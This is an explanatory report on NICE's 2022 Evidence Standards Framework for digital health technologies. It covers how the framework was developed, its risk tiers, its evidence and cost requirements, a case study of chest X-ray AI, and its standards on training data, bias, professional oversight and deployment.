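# NICE's 2022 Evidence Standards Framework and its treatment of AI

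## What the framework is and how the 2022 version was made

The Evidence Standards Framework (ESF) is a voluntary set of standards for the evidence that a digital health technology should have before the NHS or a social care organisation in the UK buys it. The framework is published by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that assesses medicines, devices and other health technologies for the NHS. NICE last revised it in August 2022, and that version was the first to cover algorithms that keep changing after they enter service. NICE defines a digital health technology as an app, standalone program or online tool meant to benefit people's health or the running of the care system. Examples range from a staff messaging service to software that speeds up the diagnosis of lung cancer.

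NICE wrote the framework for evaluators, who judge digital health products and are mostly NHS commissioners and buyers, and for companies that sell these products or plan to. According to the user guide to NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2019), digital products tend to come with less or weaker evidence than drugs or devices, partly because companies update them quickly and partly because small firms struggle to get trial expertise and research funding. As a result, buyers across the UK make inconsistent decisions. A common list of standards should make those decisions more consistent, and if enough evaluators adopt it, a company can prepare its evidence once for all of them.

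The framework does not cover software embedded in a physical medical device, surgical robots, tools for training staff or tools for collecting research data. If the NHS already uses a product, evaluators can wait to assess it until its contract next comes up for renewal. If one website gives access to several programmes, such as for different mental health conditions, the evaluator should judge each programme separately because the patients and outcomes differ.

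### Legal status and neighbouring schemes

Use of the framework is voluntary, as NICE states in the current text of its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated on 9 August 2022. Meeting the standards does not amount to NICE endorsement or NHS approval. A company whose product meets them may claim only that a named evaluator assessed the product against the framework and approved it for a stated purpose in a stated area. NICE explains in the user guide that the framework is not linked to any local or national payment scheme, and that the UK has no central reimbursement for digital health products. The pressure on companies to comply therefore comes from buyers who require it.

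The framework is easy to confuse with three other schemes, one of which is medical device regulation by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA assesses whether devices, including software that counts as a device, are safe and effective enough to go on the market, and compliance is a legal duty. The framework is for judging whether a product is worth buying, and it also covers many products that the MHRA does not regulate. A company with a UKCA mark (the UK's conformity mark for devices) cannot assume that the mark alone satisfies the parts of the framework that overlap with regulation, and it still has to give the evaluator the details.

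The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria are the NHS's technical checks. A product passes or fails on clinical safety, data protection, technical security and interoperability, and receives a score for usability and accessibility. The framework covers clinical benefit and value for money. The two overlap slightly, and a company can submit the same evidence to both for the parts they share.

NICE guidance is the scheme most likely to be confused with the framework, because NICE produces both. For guidance, an independent committee spends around a year reviewing a product's clinical and economic evidence in depth, then recommends for or against its use across the NHS in England. In October 2026, for example, NICE backed AI tools for prostate MRI. The framework has no committee and leads to no national recommendation. NICE does not use it to produce guidance, and meeting its standards does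 not put a product in the queue for guidance.

These schemes overlap in practice because the voluntary framework includes several compulsory requirements. To meet its first standard, a company has to show that its product complies with the relevant safety and quality rules, which NICE says include device marking, data protection law and the NHS technical checks.

### The versions before 2022

NHS England commissioned the framework in 2018. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) describes how NICE staff and their partners built it. They searched the literature for an existing scheme they could use and shortlisted eight, but none contained defined standards of evidence that a product must meet. So they drafted their own and revised it through 13 workshops with more than 150 people from 95 organisations.

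A trial version came out in December 2018 and version 1.0 in March 2019. NICE received only 46 complete survey responses on an early version, along with 168 incomplete ones of little use, and made only minor changes. The April 2021 edition mostly changed the presentation and left the evidence requirements as they were. NICE relabelled the risk tiers with letters so that people wouldn't confuse them with device classes, merged the top two tiers, and gave each tier a single table.

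The March 2019 version of NICE's *Evidence Standards Framework for Digital Health Technologies* could be used for AI products with fixed algorithms but excluded those with adaptive algorithms, which it defined as ones that "continually and automatically change". For adaptive products, NICE referred readers to the government's code of conduct for data-driven health technology. Unsworth and colleagues report that the exclusion was one of the criteria NICE received at the start.

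The same criteria defined "fixed" broadly, excluding only products that altered themselves in use. An algorithm counted as fixed if it did not change during the contract, or if the company updated it from time to time by releasing a new version. A company could therefore retrain its model every few months and stay within the 2019 framework, as long as it released each retrained model as a new version.

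### Making the 2022 version

Work on a wider update began in June 2021. NICE wanted to bring in adaptive algorithms, to line the framework up with device regulation that was then in development, and to act on complaints from a 2019 user survey. It also wanted outside help with the AI part. In the tender, NICE's *Requirements Specification For Academic Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence*, it offered up to £100,000 for a contract running from 5 July 2021 to 30 June 2022. (The academics themselves date their commission to 2020.)

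NICE originally asked for a classification of AI technologies detailed enough to sort products for assessment, and suggested basing it on features such as the type of learning, the system's complexity and its degree of autonomy. It also asked for a recommendation on whether the existing framework could cover AI or whether AI needed its own. The 2022 version instead has a single framework and a single classification for all products, based on what a product is for, regardless of the type of learning. In its consultation response, NICE said this approach "avoids AI exceptionalism".

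The contract went to a group from the University of Birmingham, Imperial College London and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Alastair Denniston, a Birmingham member of the group, now chairs the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which is preparing recommendations for the MHRA. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* programme page lists three stages of research: a scoping review of the literature, a survey with interviews, and a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals over repeated rounds. In April 2022, NICE staff and the academics introduced the project in *Building an evidence standards framework for artificial intelligence-enabled digital health technologies*, a two-page comment by Unsworth, Wolfram and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

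*Creating an evidence standards framework for artificial intelligence enabled digital health technologies* (Macdonald, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022), a conference abstract, reports the outcome of the voting. The study consisted of two online rounds and a final consensus meeting, with 83 international participants in total. The abstract includes the thirteen final AI standards, which range from documentation of the model and its training data to an agreement, made before deployment, on how the algorithm will change and how the parties will measure the effect. It gives no threshold for agreement and no list of proposals that failed, so it is a poor guide to how contested any item was.

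NICE spread these thirteen across its general standards and weakened some of them. The experts wanted vendors to provide evidence of how a product performs in subgroups of the intended population, for instance by ethnicity or sex. Under the published framework, a company describes the make-up of its datasets and its steps to address bias, and agrees with the buyer how to detect any later fall in performance in particular groups. The framework does not list results broken down by group at the time of purchase. The experts also held that vendor and commissioner "must" agree a plan for changes before deployment, which NICE softened to "should". This change may matter less than it seems to because the framework is voluntary.

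### The consultation

In April 2022, NICE held a 17-day public consultation on a draft of 24 standards. It received 50 responses, 45 through a survey and five by email. Digital health companies submitted 38% of the survey responses, so the survey results reflect sellers' views at least as much as buyers'.

| Survey question | Result, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Are the five groups of standards appropriate? | 39 agreed |
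| Does the classification make sense? | 35 agreed |
| Does the framework cover all relevant factors? | 22 agreed |
| Would it pick out beneficial products without blocking innovation? | 25 yes, 10 no, 10 did not know |

People liked the structure but were much less sure about the coverage. The trade association techUK (2022) welcomed the aim of including all digital health technologies but asked for clearer standards and categories.

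The draft's 24 standards became 21 in the final text through three mergers. In one, NICE added the standard on testing the assumptions behind cost estimates to the budget standard. In another, it combined the plan for collecting data on a product's value with the plan for tracking its performance, and dropped an analysis of cost per use. NICE also moved compliance with safety and quality rules to the top of the list and expanded the subset of standards for products still gathering evidence from 15 to 16.

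The third merger removed a firm requirement for an interventional study, in which researchers change patients' care and measure what happens. The draft had a standard for critical situations, those in which a late or wrong result could mean death or lasting disability. It said that "more evidence or better-quality evidence is required" in these situations, and that a product that guides clinical decisions would need an interventional study. In the final text, NICE merged this standard into the general one on effectiveness and observed that buyers are likely to accept less uncertainty in such cases. Software that triages patients in an emergency can now rely on a study of test accuracy if the evaluator accepts that. NICE said it made the mergers for simplicity and gave no separate reason for dropping this requirement.

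Respondents also raised problems that redrafting could not fix. They doubted whether local evaluators had the training to apply the standards, pointed to low awareness of the framework, worried about the work involved for small companies, and asked how meeting the standards would lead to adoption or payment. NICE reasonably classed these as issues for the wider health and care system, outside the framework's remit. The framework has an effect only through local evaluators, so good drafting will not help much if they lack the skills to apply it or have never heard of it.

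### "Data-driven" instead of "AI"

The published framework has little to say about AI by name. NICE's reason, in the NICE user guide, is that the meaning of "AI" shifts between contexts and that products rely on it to very different degrees, whereas "data-driven" is easier to define. A product is data-driven if it meets either of two descriptions:

- it contains algorithms that their makers trained on patient data or datasets, whether those algorithms are fixed or adaptive;
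- it uses decision thresholds or cut-off values, for instance for diagnosing a condition, that its makers derived from patient data or datasets.

The second description covers much more than most people would call AI. A simple risk score qualifies if its cut-off came from patient records. The description would seem to exclude a program that runs on rules written by clinicians, with no thresholds taken from data, although older textbooks would have classed it as an expert system, and therefore as AI. A language model trained on general text should qualify, since the definition includes "datasets" as well as patient data.

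The framework now defines an adaptive algorithm as one that changes over time, for example by retraining on new data, and a fixed algorithm as one that stays the same unless the company releases a new version. This distinction used to determine whether the framework covered a product. It now matters much less, because NICE applies its standard on reporting changes in performance both to algorithms that retrain and to products whose companies plan to release updated versions.

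The 21 standards follow the life of a product and fall into five groups:

- design factors (9 standards);
- describing value (4), on the problem, the patients and the expected benefit;
- demonstrating performance (3);
- delivering value (2), on budget impact and cost-effectiveness;
- deployment considerations (3).

Seventeen of the framework's standards apply to every product in all three risk tiers. No standard applies only to data-driven products, but the user guide lists seven as especially relevant to them. It gives the wrong numbers for two of these.

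### Uptake and upkeep

Evidence of use is patchy. Unsworth and colleagues counted over 55,000 online views and 19,000 downloads by 2021, but these figures are better evidence of interest than of use. NICE names two users on its programme page. Health Technology Wales, the national body that appraises health technologies, uses the framework to judge whether a product is mature enough for appraisal. The Accelerated Access Collaborative, a part of NHS England, built it into its AI in Health and Care Award, a national scheme for AI products, which gave AI companies a concrete reason to read the standards. Both are national programmes with specialist staff, however, and NICE wrote the framework chiefly for local buyers. Nobody seems to have published how many local buyers have turned a product down because it fell short of the standards.

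In the 2022 edition, NICE expected to review the framework every year, with the next update to follow the MHRA's programme of reform for software and AI devices. The user guide put the first review in 2023. In copies of NICE's pages from May and June 2026, the August 2022 version was still current, nearly four years after it was published. The overview page in the May copy gave 9 August 2022 as the date of last review, and the user guide's definition of AI was unchanged in June. NICE remains interested in the subject, and its plan for 2026/27 makes the evaluation of AI-based technologies one of three areas of work.

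## How products are sorted by function and risk

An evaluator classifies a product in four steps: check that the framework covers it, establish its intended purpose, find the group that matches that purpose, and note that group's tier. The eight groups fall into three tiers, which NICE ranks by potential risk to patients and to the care system.

To be in scope, a product must have a medical, wellness or efficiency purpose, and the NHS or social care must be likely to buy it. Software embedded in a medical device is out of scope, but a separate program that analyses a scanner's images is included. NICE has not applied this rule consistently. The examples in its user guide include an implanted heart monitor with detection algorithms "on the device", which should be out of scope under NICE's own rule.

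The maker states the product's intended purpose, which covers what it is for, in which patients, and who should use it, when and how. NICE adds that the purpose must take account of how people are generally likely to use the product. A company therefore can't put a diagnostic tool in a low tier just by calling it an information service, provided the evaluator checks the stated purpose against likely use.

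| Tier | Group | What the product does | Examples from NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | System service | Saves money or staff time, with no measurable health outcome for individual patients | Electronic prescribing without advice on individual patients; an app for documenting patient encounters |
| B | Communicating about health and care | Connects patients with professionals, carers or peers | Messaging between practitioners and patients |
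| B | Health and care diaries | Records a person's own data, which stays with that person | Mood diaries; data from fitness wearables |
| B | Promoting good health | Gives general information, the same for everyone | Mindfulness courses; self-care advice for lymphoedema |
| C | Inform clinical management | Sends data to a professional for later review, or gives personalised health guidance | Blood pressure history for a later appointment |
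| C | Drive clinical management | Aids diagnosis or treatment, triages patients, or picks up early signs of disease | Heart rate analysis to help a clinician diagnose arrhythmia; risk prediction |
| C | Diagnose a condition | Provides information for immediate or near-term diagnosis, screening or detection | Image analysis in acute stroke |
| C | Treat a condition | Provides therapy, or information for immediate or near-term treatment | A behavioural therapy programme for insomnia |

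Small differences in function can move a product from tier B to tier C. A symptom diary is tier B if the data stays with the patient, but tier C if the app automatically shares the data with a care team. An app with relaxing sleep music is tier B, but a programme that offers therapy for insomnia is tier C.

NICE sorts products within tier C mainly by how soon someone will act on their information. Products that diagnose or treat should trigger immediate or near-term action, unlike products that inform. The "drive" group is awkward because NICE excludes any product whose information triggers such action, yet includes triage systems, which usually exist to prompt it.

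If a product has purposes in different tiers, the highest tier applies, so an app that combines a health diary with a treatment is tier C. Within a tier, the evaluator uses the highest group among the functions the buyer is considering. The same product can therefore be classed as "inform" for a hospital that wants only its data sharing and "treat" for one that wants the full service.

### Changes from the earlier tiers

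The 2019 version had ten groups in four tiers (1, 2, 3a and 3b). NICE merged tiers 3a and 3b into tier C in 2021, and in 2022 it replaced their six groups with the current four. It left tier A unchanged and simplified the groups in tier B.

The 2022 framework requires less evidence for some products than the 2019 version did. In 2019, NICE put weight-loss programmes and aids to good sleep in tier 3a if a professional prescribed them, and they needed at least a study with comparative data. General weight-loss and sleep products are now in tier B, which requires no effectiveness study. Remote monitoring that automatically sent data to clinicians was in tier 3b, which required at least an interventional study. This monitoring now counts as "inform" if the clinicians will only review the data later, and a real-world evaluation can then be enough.

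NICE also dropped the two levels of evidence it had set for each tier in 2019, a minimum level and a "best practice" level for products with a particular risk, such as vulnerable users or serious consequences if the product failed. For everything in tier 3b, including diagnosis, best practice meant randomised controlled trials. A buyer of high-risk diagnostic software could cite the 2019 text to ask for such a trial, but has much weaker grounds for doing so under the 2022 text.

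### The link to device regulation

NICE redesigned tier C to match a scheme for medical software from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators that includes the MHRA. The scheme assigns a risk category based on the seriousness of the patient's situation or condition and the significance of the software's information, meaning whether it informs a decision, drives it, or is used to diagnose or treat. NICE translates these categories into the UK's device classes, from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk).

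| Tier C group | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2a |
| Drive | Class 1 | Class 2a | Class 2b |
| Diagnose | Class 2a | Class 2b | Class 3 |
| Treat | Class 2a | Class 2b | Class 3 |

NICE calls this a "potential mapping" because the class can also depend on who uses the software, how closely professionals oversee it and how easily they can check its calculations. The table leaves out in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), which the forum's scheme does not cover. NICE expects most of these diagnostics to be in tier C.

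The tier C groups use only the first factor, the significance of the information. Software that detects strokes and software that diagnoses a minor rash are both in the "diagnose" group, though their likely device classes are 3 and 2a respectively. NICE addresses seriousness in the standards themselves, mainly by advising that less uncertainty is acceptable in critical situations. Using one factor makes products easier to sort, but each buyer has to decide how much more evidence a critical condition requires.

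### What the tier decides

Seventeen of the 21 standards apply to products in every tier. Tier B products have to meet three more, which cover reliable health information, credibility with UK professionals, and safeguarding where users are vulnerable or can contact one another. Tier C products have to meet all of these plus standard 14, on effectiveness. Of the four standards that depend on tier, standard 14 is likely to be the most expensive to meet, since it can require a clinical study.

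To meet standard 14, a company has to show that its product affects how clinicians manage a condition in a setting relevant to the UK, or that it gives reliable test results that they can use. NICE generally favours studies with a comparison group. It also often values prospective studies, which researchers plan before collecting the data, above retrospective ones, which use existing records. The research should be on the product itself, and a company that relies on studies of a similar product has to explain why the results carry over. The type of study depends on the group:

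- **Inform:** a real-world evaluation of clinical usefulness, or an accuracy study if the product is a diagnostic.
- **Drive:** at least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK, showing improvement in an outcome such as patients' health, test accuracy or time to diagnosis. It can be an interventional study, a prospective observational study, an accuracy study or a concordance study, which measures agreement with tests already in use.
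- **Diagnose:** at least one high-quality study using the product, which may measure accuracy or concordance with current practice.
- **Treat:** at least one high-quality interventional study showing better clinical or patient outcomes, compared with care that the NHS already provides. NICE prefers randomised trials where they are appropriate, but may accept good comparative studies of real-world use.

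When the software and the existing test disagree, a concordance study can't show which was right. An accuracy study avoids this problem by checking results against a reference standard, the best available method of finding out who has the condition. But NICE warns that "test accuracy alone does not demonstrate clinical utility". An accurate result helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action does some good. NICE suggests linking accuracy results to existing research on what happens to patients after diagnosis, including research on other technologies. However, it says only that companies "may need" to do this, so a buyer who doesn't insist on it could accept evidence of accuracy alone.

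### Evidence on cost

Standard 17 requires all companies to provide a budget impact analysis, which estimates what the product will cost and save the buyer compared with current practice, usually over five years. For tiers B and C, the analysis includes the costs of purchase, maintenance, staffing, training and IT, and the company varies its assumptions to see how much the result changes. A simpler comparison may be enough for tier A.

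Under standard 18, NICE asks for a cost-effectiveness analysis when a product carries high financial risk, regardless of its tier. The risk is high when buying or introducing the product would cost a lot relative to the buyer's budget. A national staffing system in tier A might need an analysis, while a treatment app for a single GP practice might not. One accepted form is cost–utility analysis, which compares the cost with the gain in length and quality of life. If that measure doesn't suit the product, the company can list the costs and effects side by side without combining them.

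Each organisation decides what counts as substantial. The same product may therefore need the analysis in one area but not another, which works against NICE's hope that companies could prepare their evidence once for all buyers.

### A worked example: software that reads chest X-rays

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covers 14 products for adults whose GPs had sent them for an X-ray. It is an early value assessment, a type of NICE guidance on promising products that still lack evidence. The assessment is separate from the framework, but the products are a good test of the framework's classification.

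The software is separate from the X-ray machine, so it is in scope. It looks for abnormalities that suggest lung cancer, and a radiologist or radiographer makes the final decision. That clearly puts it in tier C, where all 21 standards apply. Its group is less clear, because NICE's user guide lists a tool to "fast-track the diagnosis of suspected lung cancer" under "diagnose" but puts triage and aids to diagnosis under "drive". Some of the 14 products move suspicious images up the queue, most mark abnormalities, and a few offer a diagnosis. A product that both triages and diagnoses belongs under "diagnose" by the highest-purpose rule, while one that only reorders the queue seems to fit better under "drive".

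The choice makes little difference to the evidence needed, because NICE accepts an accuracy study for either group and gives the same warning about it. The requirements for "drive" are slightly stricter because NICE repeats there that the study should be in a setting relevant to the UK.

The choice between "drive" and "diagnose" matters more for the match with device classes. In NICE's table, "drive" corresponds to class 2a and "diagnose" to class 2b if lung cancer counts as a serious condition. If it counts as critical, "drive" corresponds to 2b and "diagnose" to 3. Of the 14 products, 11 were class 2a and three were class 2b. This fits "drive" better than NICE's choice of "diagnose", but the mapping is too rough to settle which is right.

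The committee's findings also show why NICE warns against relying on accuracy. The committee had no evidence for ten of the products. For the others it had 11 studies, all retrospective, and only one was clearly in patients referred by GPs. Most of these patients do not have lung cancer. Hospital patients are more likely to have disease, often at a later stage when it is easier to see, so an accuracy figure from a hospital may not hold for GP referrals. A company could still have submitted a hospital study under standard 14, and the buyer would have had to notice that the patients were different.

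It was also unknown whether the software would save radiologists time or take up more of it. NICE concluded that the NHS should not use it for clinical decisions until there was more evidence. Centres already using it could continue, but only alongside clinician review and as part of an evaluation. NICE wanted data on the number of patients sent for CT scans, the time to diagnosis and the cost. NICE's *Evidence gaps* points out that unnecessary CT referrals cost the NHS money and may cause anxiety.

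NICE last reviewed this guidance in February 2025, when it removed one product that was no longer sold in the UK and left the other recommendations unchanged. The government has continued to invest in the field, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) describes its most recent investment.

### AI and products with many uses

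Using AI does not in itself raise a product's tier. A machine-learning tool that plans staff rotas is tier A, while a simple calculator can be tier C if clinicians use it to manage patients. In 2019, NICE included AI in its questions for identifying higher-risk products, but the only consequence was a referral to the government's code of conduct. Sorting by purpose is a sensible guide to harm because a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether a formula or a neural network produced it.

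General-purpose language models are harder to classify. The review *Large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists drafting clinical notes, summarising patient histories and helping to suggest diagnoses among their capabilities. A product that does all three is tier C under the highest-purpose rule. But a company can sell the same model only for note-taking, and the user guide's tier A examples include an app for documenting patient encounters. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up, seem to belong in tier A too.

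An AI scribe in tier A needs no effectiveness study, but if it leaves a drug allergy out of the notes, the error could affect the patient's care months later. An evaluator could argue for tier C on the grounds that NICE excludes from tier A anything that influences treatment or diagnosis, and that the intended purpose has to reflect likely use. Careful evaluators could disagree about whether an occasional mistake in a record counts as influence. The case is clearer if the maker later adds diagnostic suggestions, since NICE asks for a new evaluation when added functions change a product's group.

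Language models can also act as a front end to other software. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) describes systems in which clinicians ask a model questions and it uses external tools, such as risk scores, to answer them. A risk score by itself belongs under "drive". NICE's rule for platforms is to judge each programme separately, but that fits these systems poorly because the model could misreport a sound score. An evaluator would have to ask for evidence on the two together.

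### How demanding the evidence should be

Matching evidence to risk is less common than it sounds. Rödiger, Wittich and colleagues (2026), in *Frameworks for assessing digital health technologies*, reviewed 60 frameworks and found only three that sort products into groups and vary the assessment or the evidence accordingly. NICE's was one, and another had adopted NICE's classification. (The review team included a NICE researcher.)

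In *Aligning vision and reality*, Das-Gupta and Begley (2026) recommend the framework as a model for regulators and want similar tiers for AI, especially adaptive AI. They are directors of the Health Innovation Network in south London, which is helping four NHS trusts buy and introduce AI note-taking tools. They know the practical side well, but they also have a stake in AI adoption.

Some critics think NICE asks for too much evidence. Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Digital Health Technologies*, argue that it relies on extensive clinical trials, which small firms can't afford and which don't suit algorithms that keep learning. They would prefer an initial review of early data, then continuous reassessment as real-world data comes in. Their article is a viewpoint with no new data. It wrongly describes the requirements as mandated and exaggerates the role of trials. Its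 main example, the portable heart-rhythm recorder KardiaMobile, is a kind of product that NICE lists under "drive", where an accuracy study can be enough. The point about small firms is stronger, since even one good study is a large expense for them.

A 2026 article in *The BMJ*, *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, raises the opposite concern. NHS England is putting £10 billion over three years into a technology programme that it expects to produce £41 billion in benefits, much of it from AI triage in the NHS App and AI voice-recording tools. The article contrasts this with new medicines, which go through regulatory approval and NICE assessment and are expected to undergo randomised trials before widespread use. GMJ News' *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (2026) summarises the article as saying that digital systems face "far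 weaker evidence standards than medicines".

The framework supports this criticism for both kinds of tool. In *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, Stan (2026) reports that the triage tool will send patients to a GP, a pharmacy or A&E and should reach 200,000 people in its first year, but that health leaders question the evidence for it. The tool belongs under "drive" because it affects access to care. On a lenient reading, one study of how well it agrees with current triage would satisfy standard 14. Note-taking tools are probably tier A and would need no effectiveness study. NICE therefore asks for relatively little evidence on products from which the NHS expects much of its return.

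NICE chose this level because it wanted standards that were "realistic and achievable" for companies but high enough to give the health system confidence. It also designed the framework for local and regional purchases, which usually need less evidence than a national recommendation. These are good reasons not to demand a randomised trial of every app that a single hospital wants to try, especially when the app may change before the trial ends. They apply much less to a triage tool for the whole of England, because a single trial could inform every later decision about the tool and would cost very little compared with £10 billion.

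## What developers report about data, bias and human oversight

Data-driven products can carry risks that other software doesn't. The user guide lists seven standards that NICE wrote with those risks in mind:

| Standard | Subject | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Inequalities and bias | How it considered health inequalities, and what it did about algorithmic bias |
| 5 | Data practices | Details of the data it used to build and test the product |
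| 6 | Professional oversight | How closely professionals should supervise the product in use |
| 15 | Real-world evidence | Evidence from use in UK services |
| 16 | Performance over time | A monitoring plan agreed with the evaluator |
| 19 | Deployment requirements | The input data and infrastructure that the product needs |
| 20 | Communication and training | How users will learn what the outputs mean |

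The guide numbers the last two standards 20 and 21, but the titles it gives are those of 19 and 20. A reader who looks them up by number will miss the standard on input data and instead find one on load testing, which covers whether the servers can handle enough users.

All seven apply in every tier, including to products without AI. For example, the maker of a machine-learning tool for staff rotas has to describe its training data. A messaging service without AI has no training data to report, but the company still has to state its infrastructure needs and its plans for training staff.

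### Training and validation data

Under standard 5, datasets used to train, validate or develop a product should be of high quality. NICE doesn't define high quality, but says one indicator is whether the company can supply six kinds of information. Software that grades retinal photographs for damage from diabetes is a good test of what each kind can reveal, because several companies already sell it.

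The company first names the datasets it used for training and validation, with their source and version. A buyer can then check whether the company tested the product on its training data, which would make it look more accurate than it will be with new patients. Medical researchers usually use "validation" to mean the final test, while machine-learning engineers often mean an intermediate check for tuning the model, so a buyer should ask which one the company means.

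Results from a large dataset can still be due to chance if few people in it had the disease. *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* describes a system that predicts who will develop diabetic eye disease. Its developers had data on 72,559 eyes, but only 232 developed retinopathy serious enough for referral within two years. The test set from a second screening programme had 11 such eyes out of 2,842, so one extra miss would lower the detection rate by nine percentage points. NICE asks for the size of each dataset but not for the number of people in it who had the disease, which is often the more useful figure.

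The company also explains how it labelled the data and established the "ground truth", the answers it treats as correct. If the labels are unreliable, the model learns the mistakes, and a test against similar labels won't reveal them. Even specialists disagree about retinal photographs. In *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, retinal specialists graded 200 photographs with an agreement score of 0.628, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Medical students scored 0.446. Experts can agree on a better method than relying on one person's opinion. *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms* reports how a panel voted over several rounds on reference standards for testing AI that screens for another retinal disease. NICE doesn't recommend a method, so a company can answer the question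 by reporting that it relied on a single grader.

How and why the data were collected can show that the test conditions differed from the buyer's. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* tested two commercial retinal systems on images from a German centre for heart disease and diabetes. One make of camera produced 97.7% of the images, so the results provide little evidence about other cameras. Patients at a specialist centre may also differ from people who come for routine screening, a concern that also applies to the hospital studies of chest X-ray software.

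NICE asks how diverse the datasets are and how well they reflect the target population. In the prediction study, 27.7% of people in the development data were Black and 6.5% South Asian, compared with 5.7% and 22.7% in the second programme. A buyer in the second area could see from these figures that the developers had relatively little data on South Asian people, one of the area's largest groups. Some companies will be unable to give this breakdown. The German researchers note that their country's law and history restrict routine collection of ethnicity data. Without the breakdown, a UK buyer would have to treat performance across ethnic groups as unknown and test it locally.

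Finally, the company must declare any synthetic data (artificial records or images). The developers of the prediction system used synthetic retinal images to supplement their real ones. This can help when real cases are scarce, but a model may learn features of the artificial images that don't occur in real patients. Synthetic cases can also distort the threshold at which a product raises an alarm. If half the training images show disease but only one in 300 real eyes has it, a threshold chosen on the training mix could produce many false alarms. NICE therefore asks for real data on how the company set its thresholds and how they fit with current care.

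NICE adds that companies with machine-learning products should follow the MHRA's guiding principles on good machine learning practice. The MHRA published these ten principles in 2021 with the US and Canadian regulators. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued an international version in January 2025, but NICE's text still links to the MHRA's page. One principle is that developers should keep training and test data independent, a requirement that is not explicit in standard 5.

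### Algorithmic bias

Standard 4 covers health inequalities in general. Every company describes how it considered them when designing the product, any benefits the product may have, and its efforts to limit harm. A company that claims to reduce an inequality needs evidence, for example that the product improves access for people whom services struggle to reach. If the product is entering a programme that is still gathering evidence, a plan for collecting that evidence is enough.

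For data-driven products, the company also describes "any actions taken" in the design to reduce algorithmic bias that could affect some groups more than others. For example, it might have collected more data from a group with few patients in the training set. The wording doesn't require any action, so a company that took none can say so.

Buyers can't tell from a description of the steps taken whether they worked. They need results for each group, which the framework does not list but which buyers can and should ask for. Suppose that a product detects 95% of cases in nine-tenths of patients but only 70% in the remaining tenth. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the overall detection rate is 92.5%, which hides the difference. In eye screening, some AI grading systems may perform differently depending on patients' ethnicity or age, according to the UK National Screening Committee's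 *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye screening programme* (2026).

### Professional oversight

Under standard 6, the company decides during design how much professional oversight the product will need, and describes it to the buyer. NICE gives three examples:

- an expert reviews each output, case by case;
- experts periodically review trends across the outputs;
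- someone monitors how often professionals override the product.

Oversight should be closer when a failure would do more harm, and the professionals concerned have to find the arrangement acceptable.

Case-by-case review can catch individual errors, provided the reviewer doesn't simply approve the software's suggestions. Reviewing trends can reveal a gradual rise in urgent referrals that would be hard to notice one patient at a time. Override counts are harder to interpret, because a low count may mean that the product is usually right or that staff have stopped checking.

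In eye screening, the form of human oversight determines whether anyone could notice a case the software misses. The UK National Screening Committee explains that a first grader looks at every patient's images, and a second grader checks those that show signs of damage or are hard to read. If software replaces the first grader, people see only the images it flags. Macdonald, Dinnes and colleagues (2024) report in *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software* that Scotland has worked this way for more than a decade. Half the images that the Scottish software graded in 2018 needed no further human review. In an earlier study, the software detected 90.5% of cases with referable disease or ungradable images and missed the rest.

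No expert individually reviews the cases the software clears, so no one can override those results. Only a periodic recheck of cleared pictures would find the mistakes. A company could appear to meet standard 6 by promising expert review of every flagged case, and the buyer would have to notice that the more dangerous errors are among the unflagged cases.

### Deployment requirements and explanations for users

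People who commented on the drafts told NICE that many products need significant recalibration at each new site. Software that analyses scans may give slightly different results with different scanners, even different models of the same machine. Standard 19 is NICE's response. The company describes:

- the input data in full, with a data dictionary that defines each item;
- how much missing or poor-quality data the product can tolerate, as a figure, and how it handles extreme values;
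- how data will flow through the buyer's systems;
- the data formats and quality it needs, such as DICOM, the usual format for medical images;
- the minimum infrastructure.

These details can decide whether a product is usable. The Scottish software can't process photographs centred on the optic disc, which screening programmes elsewhere in the UK take, and Macdonald and colleagues report that no one outside Scotland has adopted it. They also warn that the cost of updating IT systems could make an otherwise good product uneconomic. A product that passes all poor-quality photographs to staff will also save less time than its accuracy suggests. In the study of 200 retinal photographs, 32 were of poor quality.

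NICE included standard 20 because a data-driven product's effectiveness depends on its users as well as its algorithm. The company must explain the product's outputs, benefits and limitations to patients and professionals, and describe how it will train users and, where needed, obtain consent. It may supply a model card, a short document that helps people decide when to use the product. Users also need to know how to interpret the output, which could be a risk score, a set of probabilities or a recommendation for another test. For instance, a score of 80 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of disease, and a clinician who reads it that way could order the wrong tests.

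### Whether buyers can judge the answers

In these five standards, NICE mainly asks developers to disclose information. It sets no minimum for dataset size, accuracy or subgroup performance. The user guide leaves local clinicians and commissioners to assess the quality of the evidence, but respondents to the 2022 consultation doubted that these groups had the training to do so.

A buyer can use some of the answers fairly easily, by comparing the patients in the datasets with its own and the cameras in the study with those in its clinics. Only a specialist can judge whether the labels are sound or whether 232 cases are enough to train a model. The framework also gives the buyer no way to check that the company's account is true, beyond asking for documents or testing the product.

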